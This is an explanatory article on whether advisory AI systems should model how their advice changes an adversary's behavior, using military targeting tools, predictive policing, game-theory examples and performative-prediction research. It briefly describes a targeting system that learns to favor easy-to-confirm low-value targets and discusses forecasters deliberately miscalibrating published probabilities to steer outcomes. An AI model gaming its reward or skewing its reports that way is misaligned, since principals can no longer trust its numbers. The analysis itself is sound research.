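# Should advisory AI model how its own recommendations change an adversary's behavior?

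## How can advice change what an adversary does?

Advisory AI systems issue forecasts or recommendations and leave the decision to someone else. Commanders use them to rank targets, and firms use them to set prices. Many of these settings involve an opponent, such as an enemy force or a rival company, that may change its plans because of the advice. A recommendation that was sound when the system made it may then become unsound. Whether an advisory system should model its own effect on the opponent is a question for game theory and the study of forecasting as much as for AI safety.

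The *adviser* is the AI system, which recommends but does not act. The *principal* is the person or organization that receives the advice and decides whether to follow it. The *adversary* is the opponent whose choices affect the principal and who may adapt to the advice.

### Where AI advises in contests today

Military staffs have gone furthest in using advisory AI. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe tools that combine intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. On request, the tools match a target with a munition and an available aircraft or other platform. A human officer still authorizes the strike.

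US forces use the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, it helped officers pick targets and generated courses of action for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September.

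Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries deploy such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He said the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. That depends partly on how Iran would adapt. By July the US commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still striking US forces in the region. The episode suggests it is worth asking whether an adviser that modelled Iranian adaptation would have done better, though it does not test this.

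An older example is PredPol, a crime-prediction program that marked 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map for each shift and advised police officers to spend their free time patrolling them. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analyzed 5.9 million of these predictions, sent to 38 US agencies over nearly three years. Most of the agencies that answered the reporters' questions had stopped using the software by then. The US Coast Guard now plans to adopt Maven, according to Harper's *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026).

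Software such as RealPage's recommends rents to landlords, who compete with other landlords for tenants. People also take bargaining problems to general-purpose chatbots. In Gizmodo's *Leaked ChatGPT Conversations*, a user who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy multinational asked how to pay an Amazonian indigenous community as little as possible for land the company needed for a dam.

### Act, policy and recommendation

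CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models are lacking. Unlike a shell's trajectory, an enemy's next move may depend on the forecast, so it helps to specify what the enemy is responding to.

An adversary can react to the principal's *act*, the adviser's *policy*, or the *recommendation* itself. Suppose a town's police follow patrol software. A burglar who sees a patrol car and goes home is reacting to the act. This is ordinary strategy, and the burglar would do the same if a sergeant with a paper map had sent the car. A burglar who watches for a month, learns that a car visits the same block every evening, and plans around it is reacting to the policy, which is the rule the adviser uses to turn situations into recommendations, including any randomization. A burglar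 who changes plans after getting a copy of tonight's map is reacting to the recommendation, and can do so before any car has moved, even if the police ignore the map.

When an adversary reacts to the policy or the recommendation, the adviser's own output helps cause the behavior it is trying to predict. These reactions also make its existing data less reliable. For example, if the town's crime records date from years when patrols kept to one block, they show how burglars behave under that rule, but are a poor guide to what burglars will do once the adviser recommends a different one.

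### Four channels

Advice can reach the adversary in several ways, most plainly when the adversary sees it. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a criminal defendant, Bradley Heppner, could not withhold his written exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from prosecutors. FBI agents had seized about 31 documents recording those exchanges, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant's Case-Strategy Communications with Gen-AI Tool Not Privileged* (2026) explains that the documents concerned case strategy, so the prosecution could prepare for arguments the defense had not yet made. Other litigants may be able to keep such material protected, as AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the decision with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected AI-assisted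 legal work. Advice can also be exposed outside court. Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported that chats users had shared by link turned up in Google searches in July 2026.

An adversary who never sees the advice may still infer it from repeated conduct. PredPol's output was very regular: a few neighborhoods drew more than 11,000 predictions each, while many others went years without one. Anybody watching the patrol cars could in principle have learned the pattern, provided that the officers actually went where the software sent them. The Markup could not establish that they did. Only one agency of the 38 supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were inside the boxes, and those data were sparse. Places with many predictions also tended to have high arrest rates, which suggests that the software mostly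 recommended areas the police already frequented. A burglar would then be learning a police habit and would not need to know that software stood behind it. A lawyer for the sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, declined even to confirm that the office used PredPol, for fear that would-be criminals might outwit it. The worry was hypothetical, and The Markup describes no offender who managed it. (The predictions themselves, as it happens, sat in open cloud storage that the reporters reached through a link on the Los Angeles police website.)

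An adversary can predict roughly what the adviser will recommend without a leak or a record of conduct if it can run the same model or has read the same doctrine. Klare dates the merger of Claude into Maven to late 2024, and The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes Claude as an additional reasoning layer there. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked actor had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. So people on both sides of the conflict have used models from the same family, though the US government has since barred Anthropic from military work. None of these accounts suggests that anyone in Iran asked Claude what Maven would advise, and the answer would have been inexact because Maven draws on US radar, drone and satellite data that an outsider lacks.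 Doctrine can make advice predictable even without a shared model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system rewarded for advice "coherent with existing doctrine" may perform poorly against irregular tactics, and an opponent who knows the doctrine can choose such tactics for that reason.

An adversary sometimes reacts to the existence of an adviser, without needing to know what it recommends. On March 31, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies, including Palantir and Microsoft, as legitimate targets. Their statement called American technology and AI companies "the key element in designing and tracking terror targets," as The Next Web's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) reported. Iran had already struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates at the start of that month, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks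 on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The motive for those strikes is uncertain. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* notes that data centers are large, fragile and without air defenses of their own, so Iran may have hit them because they were easy targets. There is better evidence of the motive for a later attack, on July 21, against an Amazon site in Bahrain. Egypt Independent reports that Iran explained that strike by Amazon's business as a cloud provider.

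Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence in War* that if AI becomes good at solving a given military problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem." Their examples include poisoning the data the system learns from and attacking the cohesion of the alliance that uses it.

### A game with two gates

A small game shows how much the defending side loses from such reactions. One guard protects a compound with two gates. Each night the guard stands at one gate and an attacker tries one gate, neither knowing the other's choice. If they choose the same gate, the attack fails and the defending side loses nothing. Otherwise, it loses 3 if the attack is at the main gate and 1 if it is at the side gate.

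| Loss to the defending side | Attack on main gate | Attack on side gate |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at main gate | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at side gate | 3 | 0 |

Shubik and Weber, in *Systems Defense Games*, trace this family of games to the French mathematician Émile Borel, who imagined a defender holding three points against an aggressor of equal strength. Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949), at the RAND Corporation, analyzed attack and defense in *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, where each opponent knows the other's capacities but not the other's choice of strategy.

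This example assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the defending side loses, which makes it a *zero-sum game*. Many real contests are not zero-sum, since two negotiators can both gain from a deal and two armies can both lose from a war. A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If the guard always stands at the main gate, the attacker's best response is the side gate, and the defending side loses 1 a night. The guard's best response is to move to the side gate, but then the attacker's best response is the main gate, and the loss rises to 3. The guard would then do better to return to the main gate, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

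The way out is a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Let the guard stand at the main gate with probability *p*. An attack on the main gate succeeds only when the guard is away, so its expected cost is 3(1 − *p*). An attack on the side gate succeeds when the guard is at the main gate, so its expected cost is *p*. The attacker will pick whichever is larger. As *p* rises the first quantity falls and the second grows, and the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

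3(1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* = 3/4.

At that point the average loss is 0.75 whichever gate the attacker chooses. If the guard covers the main gate more often, say nine nights in ten, the attacker goes to the side gate and the average loss is 0.9. If the guard splits the nights evenly, the attacker goes to the main gate and the average loss is 1.5.

The same reasoning determines the attacker's mixture. If the attacker tries the main gate with probability *q*, a guard posted there loses 1 − *q* on average, and a guard posted at the side gate loses 3*q*. These losses are equal when *q* = 1/4. The two mixtures form a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

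The less valuable side gate accounts for three quarters of both the attacks and the damage. An adviser that learns from the log of past attacks and takes the attacker's habits as given might therefore recommend moving the guard there. That would leave the average loss at 0.75 while those habits last, and raise it to 3 once the attacker notices and switches to the other gate.

The simpler adviser does better against some attackers, though. Suppose an attacker picks gates by coin toss and never adapts. Guarding the main gate every night then loses only 0.5, while the three-quarters mixture still loses 0.75. If the attacker does adapt, guarding the main gate every night loses 1. Ignoring the attacker's reaction therefore reduces the loss by 0.25 if the attacker never adapts and increases it by 0.25 if the attacker does. With these numbers, ignoring the reaction is better only if the chance that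 the attacker adapts is below one half.

*Stackelberg commitment* means fixing a strategy first, so that the adversary observes it and best-responds to it. Here the guard could publish the odds of guarding each gate. An attacker who knows that the guard covers the main gate with probability three quarters still expects 0.75 from either gate, so the guard loses nothing by publishing the policy. Leaking which gate is guarded tonight, however, would help the attacker.

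### Two questions in one

Whether an adviser should model its effect on the adversary involves two questions. The first is whether it should *represent* its influence. In the two-gate example, its model would then include how the attacks depend on where it tends to send the guard. The log-reading adviser illustrates the case for this. The first argument against it is that the enemy's reaction is hard to predict. CSET lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no system can fully remove, and a poor model of the enemy's reaction could be worse than none.

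The other question is whether training should *reward* the adviser for using that influence. An adviser can predict that moving the guard would draw attacks to the main gate, and tell the principal so, even if its reward doesn't depend on the result. If its reward does depend on what happens afterwards, an adviser with no explicit model of the attacker can still learn by trial and error to favor recommendations that happen to influence the attacker. The reward may also not match what the principal wants. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a targeting system that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. In the two-gate example, an adviser scored on forecasting the attack could be right every time by keeping the guard at the main gate, but the principal would lose 1 a night instead of 0.75.

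## Can a forecast stay accurate when the people it describes react to it?

In the two-gate example, an adviser read the log of past attacks and sent the guard to the side gate, which gave the attacker a reason to switch. Its forecast was accurate until somebody acted on it. Economists debated this problem long before AI advisers existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his reasoning that any authoritative, widely read forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought this problem affected predictions about society in general.

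### Self-negating and self-fulfilling forecasts

Morgenstern's argument fits *self-negating* forecasts best. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Other forecasts bring about what they predict, as the sociologist Robert Merton described in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. For example, a bank that rates a loan applicant as likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

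*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, finds that hospital forecasts can prevent or help cause the outcomes they predict. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The hospital's records therefore don't reliably show how accurate either model is. The readmission model looks inaccurate because the follow-up care worked, and the mortality model looks accurate even if some of those patients would have lived with treatment.

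An adversary who wants to be where the guard isn't will tend to make forecasts wrong. Forecasts about adversaries can also be self-fulfilling. If an adviser forecasts an attack by a neighboring state and the principal mobilizes, the neighbor may attack because of the mobilization.

### The fixed-point argument

Three economists answered Morgenstern in two papers from 1954. They wanted to know whether a public prediction could change events and still come true. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and separated private predictions, which change nothing, from public ones, which people can act on. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll may draw voters toward the leader (a bandwagon effect) or toward the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

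Suppose a polling firm publishes a number *p* between 0 and 1 as a candidate's expected share of the vote. Let *R*(*p*) be the share that the candidate receives after voters have seen the number. The forecast comes true if *R*(*p*) = *p*, and a number with this property is a *fixed point* of *R*. The argument that one exists is short:

1. If the firm publishes 0, the actual share cannot be lower than the forecast, so *R*(*p*) − *p* is zero or positive.
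2. If the firm publishes 1, the actual share cannot be higher than the forecast, so *R*(*p*) − *p* is zero or negative.
3. Now let *p* rise gradually from 0 to 1. If *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then *R*(*p*) − *p* cannot jump either. To get from one side of zero to the other it has to pass through zero.
4. At that value of *p*, the published forecast is correct.

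Suppose an underdog effect gives a candidate a vote share of *R*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.2*p* when a polling firm publishes a forecast of *p*. If the firm publishes 60%, the candidate gets 58%, but if it publishes 58.3%, the forecast is accurate. Simon drew on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once.

This shows that an accurate public forecast exists, but gives no method for finding it. The forecaster also has to know *R*, which in a contest means knowing how an opponent would respond to forecasts that nobody has published yet.

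Simon's proof drew objections, including *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem: A refutation*. One complaint is that votes come in whole numbers, so a vote share is never continuous. That seems minor. If each of a thousand voters has a slightly different tipping point, the result moves in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, and the best forecast misses by about that much. The continuity assumption is a bigger problem when many people tip at once. Suppose a candidate gets 55% whenever the published forecast is 50% or lower, because supporters turn out, and 45% whenever it is higher, because they stay at home. Then no published forecast is correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel for the view that social reactions are rarely continuous, so the 1954 result rarely applies. In *On the predictability of economic events*,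 Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Models that change their own data

Machine learning mostly ignored the problem until recently, because its standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They write *θ* for the settings of a model and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The function *D* is the *distribution map*, and it plays the part that *R* played for a single number. A loss function ℓ(*z*; *θ*) measures how badly the model does on one data point *z*. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

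PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Neither this property nor *performative stability* implies the other. A model *θ*\* is stable if no other model would have a lower loss on *D*(*θ*\*), the data that *θ*\* produces. This comparison ignores the different data that the other models would have produced.

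A developer can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, refitting it on the data collected afterward, and seeing whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of the field, explains that checking optimality is much harder because it depends on how people would have reacted to models that nobody deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it generates never contradicts it.

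Stability and optimality both have counterparts in game theory. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches stable models to Nash equilibria, because the model is a best response to current behavior and current behavior is a response to the model. It matches optimal models to Stackelberg commitment, in which the developer picks a model while anticipating the reaction. Retraining an adviser on each new batch of data is therefore a search for a stable model, whether or not its developers have thought about the adversary. An adviser generally needs some representation of its own influence to reach optimality.

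### A coin that leans against the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Their example can describe an adversary if the coin leans against the forecast. Suppose the attacker at the two-gate compound prefers the main gate when the road is dry and the side gate when it is wet. Let *X* be +1 on dry nights and −1 on wet ones, and let *Y* be 1 if the attack comes at the main gate and 0 if it comes at the side gate. The adviser publishes a probability for the main gate, and the attacker reads it:

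Forecast = 1/2 + *tX*

P(*Y* = 1) = 1/2 + (*m* + *e*·*t*)*X*

Here *m* is the strength of the attacker's habit when the forecast does not depend on the state of the road, *t* is how much the forecast does depend on it, and *e* is the attacker's reaction to the forecast. If *m* = 0.3 and *e* = −0.5, an attacker with no forecast to react to uses the main gate on 80% of dry nights. For every ten percentage points the forecast adds to a gate's probability, the attacker becomes five points less likely to use that gate.

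The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, averaged over many nights. Write *a* = *m* + *e*·*t* for the attacker's actual lean. The average loss is then

(*t* − *a*)² + (1/4 − *a*²).

The term (*t* − *a*)² measures miscalibration, the gap between the published probability and the true one. The term 1/4 − *a*² is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probability. With the chosen numbers, the two terms add up to 0.25 − 0.6*t* + 2*t*².

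| Forecasting rule | *t* | Published chance of main gate, dry night | Actual chance | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0 | 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 0.15 | 65% | 72.5% | 0.205 |
| Stable | 0.2 | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Naive | 0.3 | 80% | 65% | 0.25 |

The naive adviser learns from a log recorded before it began publishing forecasts. When it publishes 80%, the attacker backs away, and the forecast does no better than forecasting 50% every night. The stable value solves *t* = *m* + *e*·*t*, which gives *t* = *m*/(1 − *e*) = 0.2. A principal who hears 70% from the stable adviser can treat it as the actual probability of an attack.

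The optimal value is *t* = *m*/(1 − 2*e*) = 0.15, which makes the forecasts systematically wrong. The adviser publishes 65% when the true chance is 72.5%. This understatement keeps the attacker closer to habit and easier to predict. Compared with the stable rule, the optimal rule adds about 0.006 of miscalibration and removes about 0.011 of uncertainty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits a model to current conditions, from *steering*, which pushes the data toward a distribution with lower loss. On data produced under the stable rule, the optimal rule has a loss of 0.2125, slightly worse than the stable rule's. It does better only after it is deployed and the attacker has responded.

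Most of the gain here comes from allowing for the reaction, since moving from the naive to the stable rule reduces the loss by 0.04, and moving on to the optimal rule reduces it by only another 0.005. With *m* = 0.3, that last reduction is never more than about 0.008, however strongly the attacker reacts against the forecast. A developer might well give up so small a gain and choose the stable rule, because its forecasts can be taken at face value. Keeping the forecast from the attacker would reduce the loss much further, to 0.16 under the naive rule, because the attacker would not react.

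The stable and optimal rules can also coincide. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) models a service that forecasts travel times. A forecast of a quick trip attracts drivers, who slow the road, so this forecast also works against itself. The stable forecast is still optimal because the weather and the forecast fully determine the travel time, which leaves a correct forecast with no error. In the coin model, by contrast, the forecast changes how uncertain the outcome is, and a forecaster can exploit that.

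### When retraining settles down

The adviser can reach the stable forecast without knowing *e* by repeatedly publishing a forecast, watching what happens, and refitting. In the coin model, each refit sets the new *t* to *m* + *e* times the old one. Starting from the naive 0.3, *t* moves to 0.15, 0.225, 0.1875, 0.206, and so on toward 0.2. The first refit happens to produce the optimal rule, but the next one replaces it because attacks occurred at the main gate on 72.5% of dry nights while the adviser was publishing 65%.

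Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by *e*, so the distance shrinks when *e* is between −1 and 1. At *e* = −1, the forecast alternates forever between *t* = 0.3 and *t* = 0. When *e* is below −1, the swings grow. With *e* = −1.2, the published chance for a dry night goes from 80% to 44%, then to 87%, 35%, 98% and 23%, and ends up alternating between 100% and 20%. A stable forecast still exists at about 64%, but retraining moves the forecast away from it.

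Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They call a distribution map *ε-sensitive* if changing the model by some amount never moves the data by more than *ε* times that amount. Distance between distributions here is the earth mover's distance, roughly the least work it takes to reshape one pile of data into the other. The loss must be strongly convex, which means it curves upward at least as fast as a parabola with curvature *γ*. It must also be smooth, so that a small change in the data changes its slope by at most *β* times as much. Retraining then converges to a single stable model whenever

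*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

In the coin model, this means the size of *e* must be below 1. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. When the loss is linear in the model's settings, even an arbitrarily weak reaction can keep the model jumping between extremes. The same problem can arise in contests, because the expected payoff in a game is linear in the probabilities a player chooses. In the two-gate game, an adviser that best-responds to the latest attacks will recommend one gate or the other every time, and will not find the three-quarters mixture by refitting.

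Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether a better procedure could find a stable model where retraining fails. They proved that just beyond the threshold, this is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game that is not zero-sum, a problem that probably has no efficient method. This holds even with a quadratic loss and a linear reaction. A model with one adjustable number, like the coin, is still easy to solve with algebra, and the difficulty arises only when there are many.

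A small change to training is sometimes enough to stabilize a forecast. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports that retraining can overcome strong feedback if the data contain even a small stable signal and the developer suitably normalizes the fit or regularizes it by adding a penalty for extreme settings. In the coin model with *e* = −1.2, a penalty of 0.5*t*² makes the swings shrink, and the forecast settles at *t* = 0.11. The loss there is 0.225, lower than the 0.231 at the unpenalized stable point, because less extreme forecasts do better when the adversary acts against them. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such penalties can also destroy the equilibria that made the problem interesting.

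Convergence does not guarantee a good result. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk. The same can happen with the coin if people follow the forecast. If *m* = 0 and *e* = 0.75, the road has no influence of its own and people move most of the way toward whatever the adviser predicts. Retraining then shrinks *t* by a quarter each time until the adviser always predicts one half, which is the worst available rule, with a loss of 0.25. A forecast of 100% would come true 87.5% of the time, with a loss of 0.125.

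### Adversaries who jump

Unlike the attacker in the coin example, who adjusts gradually, a *best-responding* attacker can switch targets abruptly. In the two-gate game, the best response switches from the main gate to the side gate when the guard's published probability of covering the main gate passes 75%. Raising that probability from 74% to 76% therefore moves every attack to the side gate. A change of 0.02 in the policy produces a change of 1 in the outcome, so *ε* would have to be at least 50. For a change from 74.9% to 75.1%, *ε* would have to be at least 500. No finite value covers every case, so the condition for retraining to converge cannot hold.

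*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that such jumps are also common outside contests. For example, doctors intervene when a patient's predicted risk passes a fixed threshold, which abruptly changes the patient's likelihood of illness. Farina and Perdomo consider the smoothness assumption false in many practical applications.

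Perdomo and colleagues gave an example in which no stable model exists. In the case of the gates, the attacker reads the published chance of an attack on the main gate, then goes to the side gate if that number is one half or more and to the main gate otherwise. Any number the adviser publishes is therefore wrong. An adviser that retrains will publish 1, then 0, then 1 again, and be completely wrong each time. The best fixed number is one half, which gives a loss of 0.25.

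Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that randomizing solves the problem of calibration. Suppose the adviser tosses a coin each night to decide whether to publish a 50% or 49.9% chance of an attack at the main gate. The attacker sees the number first, then goes to the side gate if it is 50% and the main gate if it is 49.9%. Over many nights, about half the attacks come at the main gate, and the forecasts average about 49.95%. Perdomo proved that randomized forecasts can match outcomes on average however people react to the published number, even if their reaction changes abruptly at some value, as long as outcomes lie in a bounded range. The forecasts can also match outcomes on average within groups of cases that the developer specifies beforehand, such as dry nights and wet nights.

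Perdomo's method starts with a period of live forecasting. Before each forecast, the algorithm scores every candidate number *p* by adding up its own past errors, giving more weight to those it made when it published a number close to *p* in a similar case. It then publishes a number whose score is zero, meaning that the weighted errors cancel out. If no number scores zero, it publishes 0 or 1, whichever corrects the errors it has been making. Errors in one direction therefore cannot pile up, whatever the adversary does next. After *n* rounds, the developer keeps all *n* forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

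Perdomo's guarantee depends on the same intermediate-value argument as the 1954 proofs. It requires only the algorithm's weighting of past errors to be continuous, which the developer can ensure, whereas Simon's proof required people's reactions to be continuous.

Later work extended the idea from calibration to stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a developer can take any learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, mix evenly over the models it produced, and get a stable mixture however people react. Farina and Perdomo then reduced the number of models the developer has to try on real people. For a convex loss and a model with *d* adjustable numbers, their procedure gets within a margin *δ* of stability after roughly *d* × log(1/*δ*) deployments, and at high accuracy no procedure can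 do much better. They note that this reduction matters because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A military adviser has a further reason to limit deployments, since the principal bears the consequences of each trial against a real enemy.

In the two-gate game, a stable mixture keeps the guard's published odds very close to three quarters, slightly above on three nights in four and slightly below on the fourth. The attacker responds by choosing the side gate three times in four, and the average loss is 0.75, the same as at the Nash equilibrium. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008) gives another way to reach equilibrium play. It proves that if all players best-respond to a shared public forecast from a suitably calibrated algorithm, the long-run frequencies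 of their actions approach Nash equilibria or averages of them. The two-gate game has only one equilibrium, so the guard's and attacker's long-run frequencies would approach it.

### Learning the reaction from data

All of these results take the distribution map as given, or assume that a developer can sample from it by deploying models. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records such a map. Collecting such a dataset would mean deploying many models on real people, which could be expensive or unethical, and it would cover only the models tried. Researchers have mostly used invented distributions, or real data with invented reactions. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, tested retraining on real credit records with simulated loan applicants who adjusted their finances to suit the bank's model. The theorems are proven, but there is little evidence of how strongly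 people react outside the simulations, and therefore of which side of the retraining threshold a given adviser would fall on.

The standard framework also assumes that people react to the model's exact parameters and finish reacting before the next round of data collection. Kehrenberg and colleagues find both assumptions unrealistic in many settings. A loan applicant sees the decision but not the parameters, and may take years to learn how to respond. An enemy may likewise need months to work out an adviser's policy. Data from the first weeks would then overstate how well the policy will work once the enemy has adapted.

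*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies models whose data shift partly because of the model and partly for unrelated reasons. Retraining on the latest data works when the shifts are mild but fails when they are unpredictable. During a war, an AI adviser may be unable to tell whether the enemy changed tactics because of the AI's recommendations or because of a fuel shortage.

The people in a test may also react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a worst case in which the wider population negates a forecast while the observed sample seems to fulfill it. For an adviser, the sample might be officers playing the enemy in an exercise, who behave as the model expects because they trained under the same doctrine. A real opponent would have good reason to behave differently. The paper also finds a trade-off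 between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Perdomo's 2025 paper warns that a forecast can meet its guarantee of calibration and still be inaccurate. Suppose the chance of an event is always one percentage point above the published forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below when it is higher, so that no single forecast is correct. An adviser can still be calibrated by switching at random between 50% and a figure just above it, but its loss is then about 0.25 and it explains none of the variation in what happens. If the adviser always published 0%, the event would occur 1% of the time and the loss would be only 0.01, the same as for always publishing 100%. The calibrated forecast is about as inaccurate as a fixed forecast can be in this example, even though it would pass any test of calibration.

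Now suppose the event is a price war, started by a rival firm that mostly does what the published forecast leads everyone to expect. A forecast of 0 leads to peace and a forecast of 1 leads to a price war. The principal cares a great deal which happens, but both forecasts get the same squared-error score. Changing the scoring rule, the formula that turns forecasts and outcomes into a score, doesn't remove the problem if the score still depends only on how well the two match.

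Researchers disagree about what a developer should do with this kind of influence. Fybish and Susnjak describe two positions set out by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the *mitigation* view, forecasters should model the reaction and correct for it, so that the forecast comes true. On the *appraisal* view, influence can be good, and forecasters may use it to bring about better outcomes. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because mitigation can lose real benefits and appraisal lets the forecaster's values shape the numbers until people have reason to distrust them. The objection to appraisal is especially strong for an adviser, because a commander who learns that the probabilities are chosen for their effect on the enemy can no longer use them to plan.

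The framework allows any loss function, including the principal's own losses. With that choice, a stable mixture is also optimal in a zero-sum game against an adversary who best-responds to what is published. The mixture loses no more than the best fixed policy would lose against the same attacks, which is never more than the equilibrium loss, and no published policy can lose less than the equilibrium loss against such an adversary. Outside zero-sum games, a stable policy may not be optimal, and an adviser that settles for one may do worse than it could have by committing to a different policy.

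Ranking policies by forecast error gives a different order from ranking them by the defender's losses. Guarding the main gate every night makes the attacks perfectly predictable, but the defender loses more than under the three-quarters mixture. Under that mixture, if the attacker plays the equilibrium response, even the best possible forecast of which gate the attacker will choose has a squared error of 0.1875.

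## When does it matter that the adversary can observe the advice?

The guard in the two-gate example could publish the odds of covering each gate without losing anything. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a policy exists in every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many actions. The guard can hold the average loss to 0.75 even if the attacker learns the guard's odds and picks the most damaging reply, and the attacker can inflict 0.75 even if the guard learns the attacker's odds and responds as well as possible. The two figures match in every such game, so neither side gains from learning the other's equilibrium odds. Conitzer (2016) concludes from this in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that the best mixed strategies to commit to publicly in these games are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies.

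An adviser that recommends the equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game therefore doesn't need to estimate how closely the adversary is watching. Other policies lack this protection. For example, guarding the main gate every night is the best policy against the coin-tossing attacker, but it loses 0.25 more than the equilibrium policy once the attacker adapts. Game theorists call this difference the policy's *exploitability*.

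### Leaking tonight's posting

What the attacker must not learn is where the guard will stand tonight. An attacker who sees the posting in time always succeeds, at a cost to the defending side of 1 when the guard is at the main gate and 3 when the guard is at the side gate. Under the three-quarters mixture the average loss becomes

(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 3) = 1.5,

which is double the loss without the leak. Conitzer explains the difference in general terms. Committing to a mixture is not the same as tossing a coin to decide which action to commit to, because in that case the opponent sees how the coin landed before moving.

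Now suppose the posting leaks on a fraction *ℓ* of nights, and on the other nights the attacker knows only the policy. The three-quarters mixture then loses 0.75 + 0.75*ℓ* on average, while guarding the main gate every night loses 1 whether or not the posting leaks. The mixture is the best policy when *ℓ* is below one third, and guarding the main gate every night is best when *ℓ* is above it. No mixture in between beats both, so the right advice changes abruptly at that point. If every posting leaks, an adviser that allows for this reduces the loss from 1.5 to 1.

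Seeing old postings helps the adversary little, except as evidence of the policy. An adviser can therefore lower *ℓ* by drawing the night's posting as late as possible while still leaving the guard time to walk to the gate.

### A game in which being watched helps

Making the advice public cannot improve on the equilibrium result in a zero-sum game, but it can help the principal considerably in other games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this benefit with a small game, shown here with the principal's payoff first.

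| | Adversary plays *c* | Adversary plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Principal plays *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Principal plays *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

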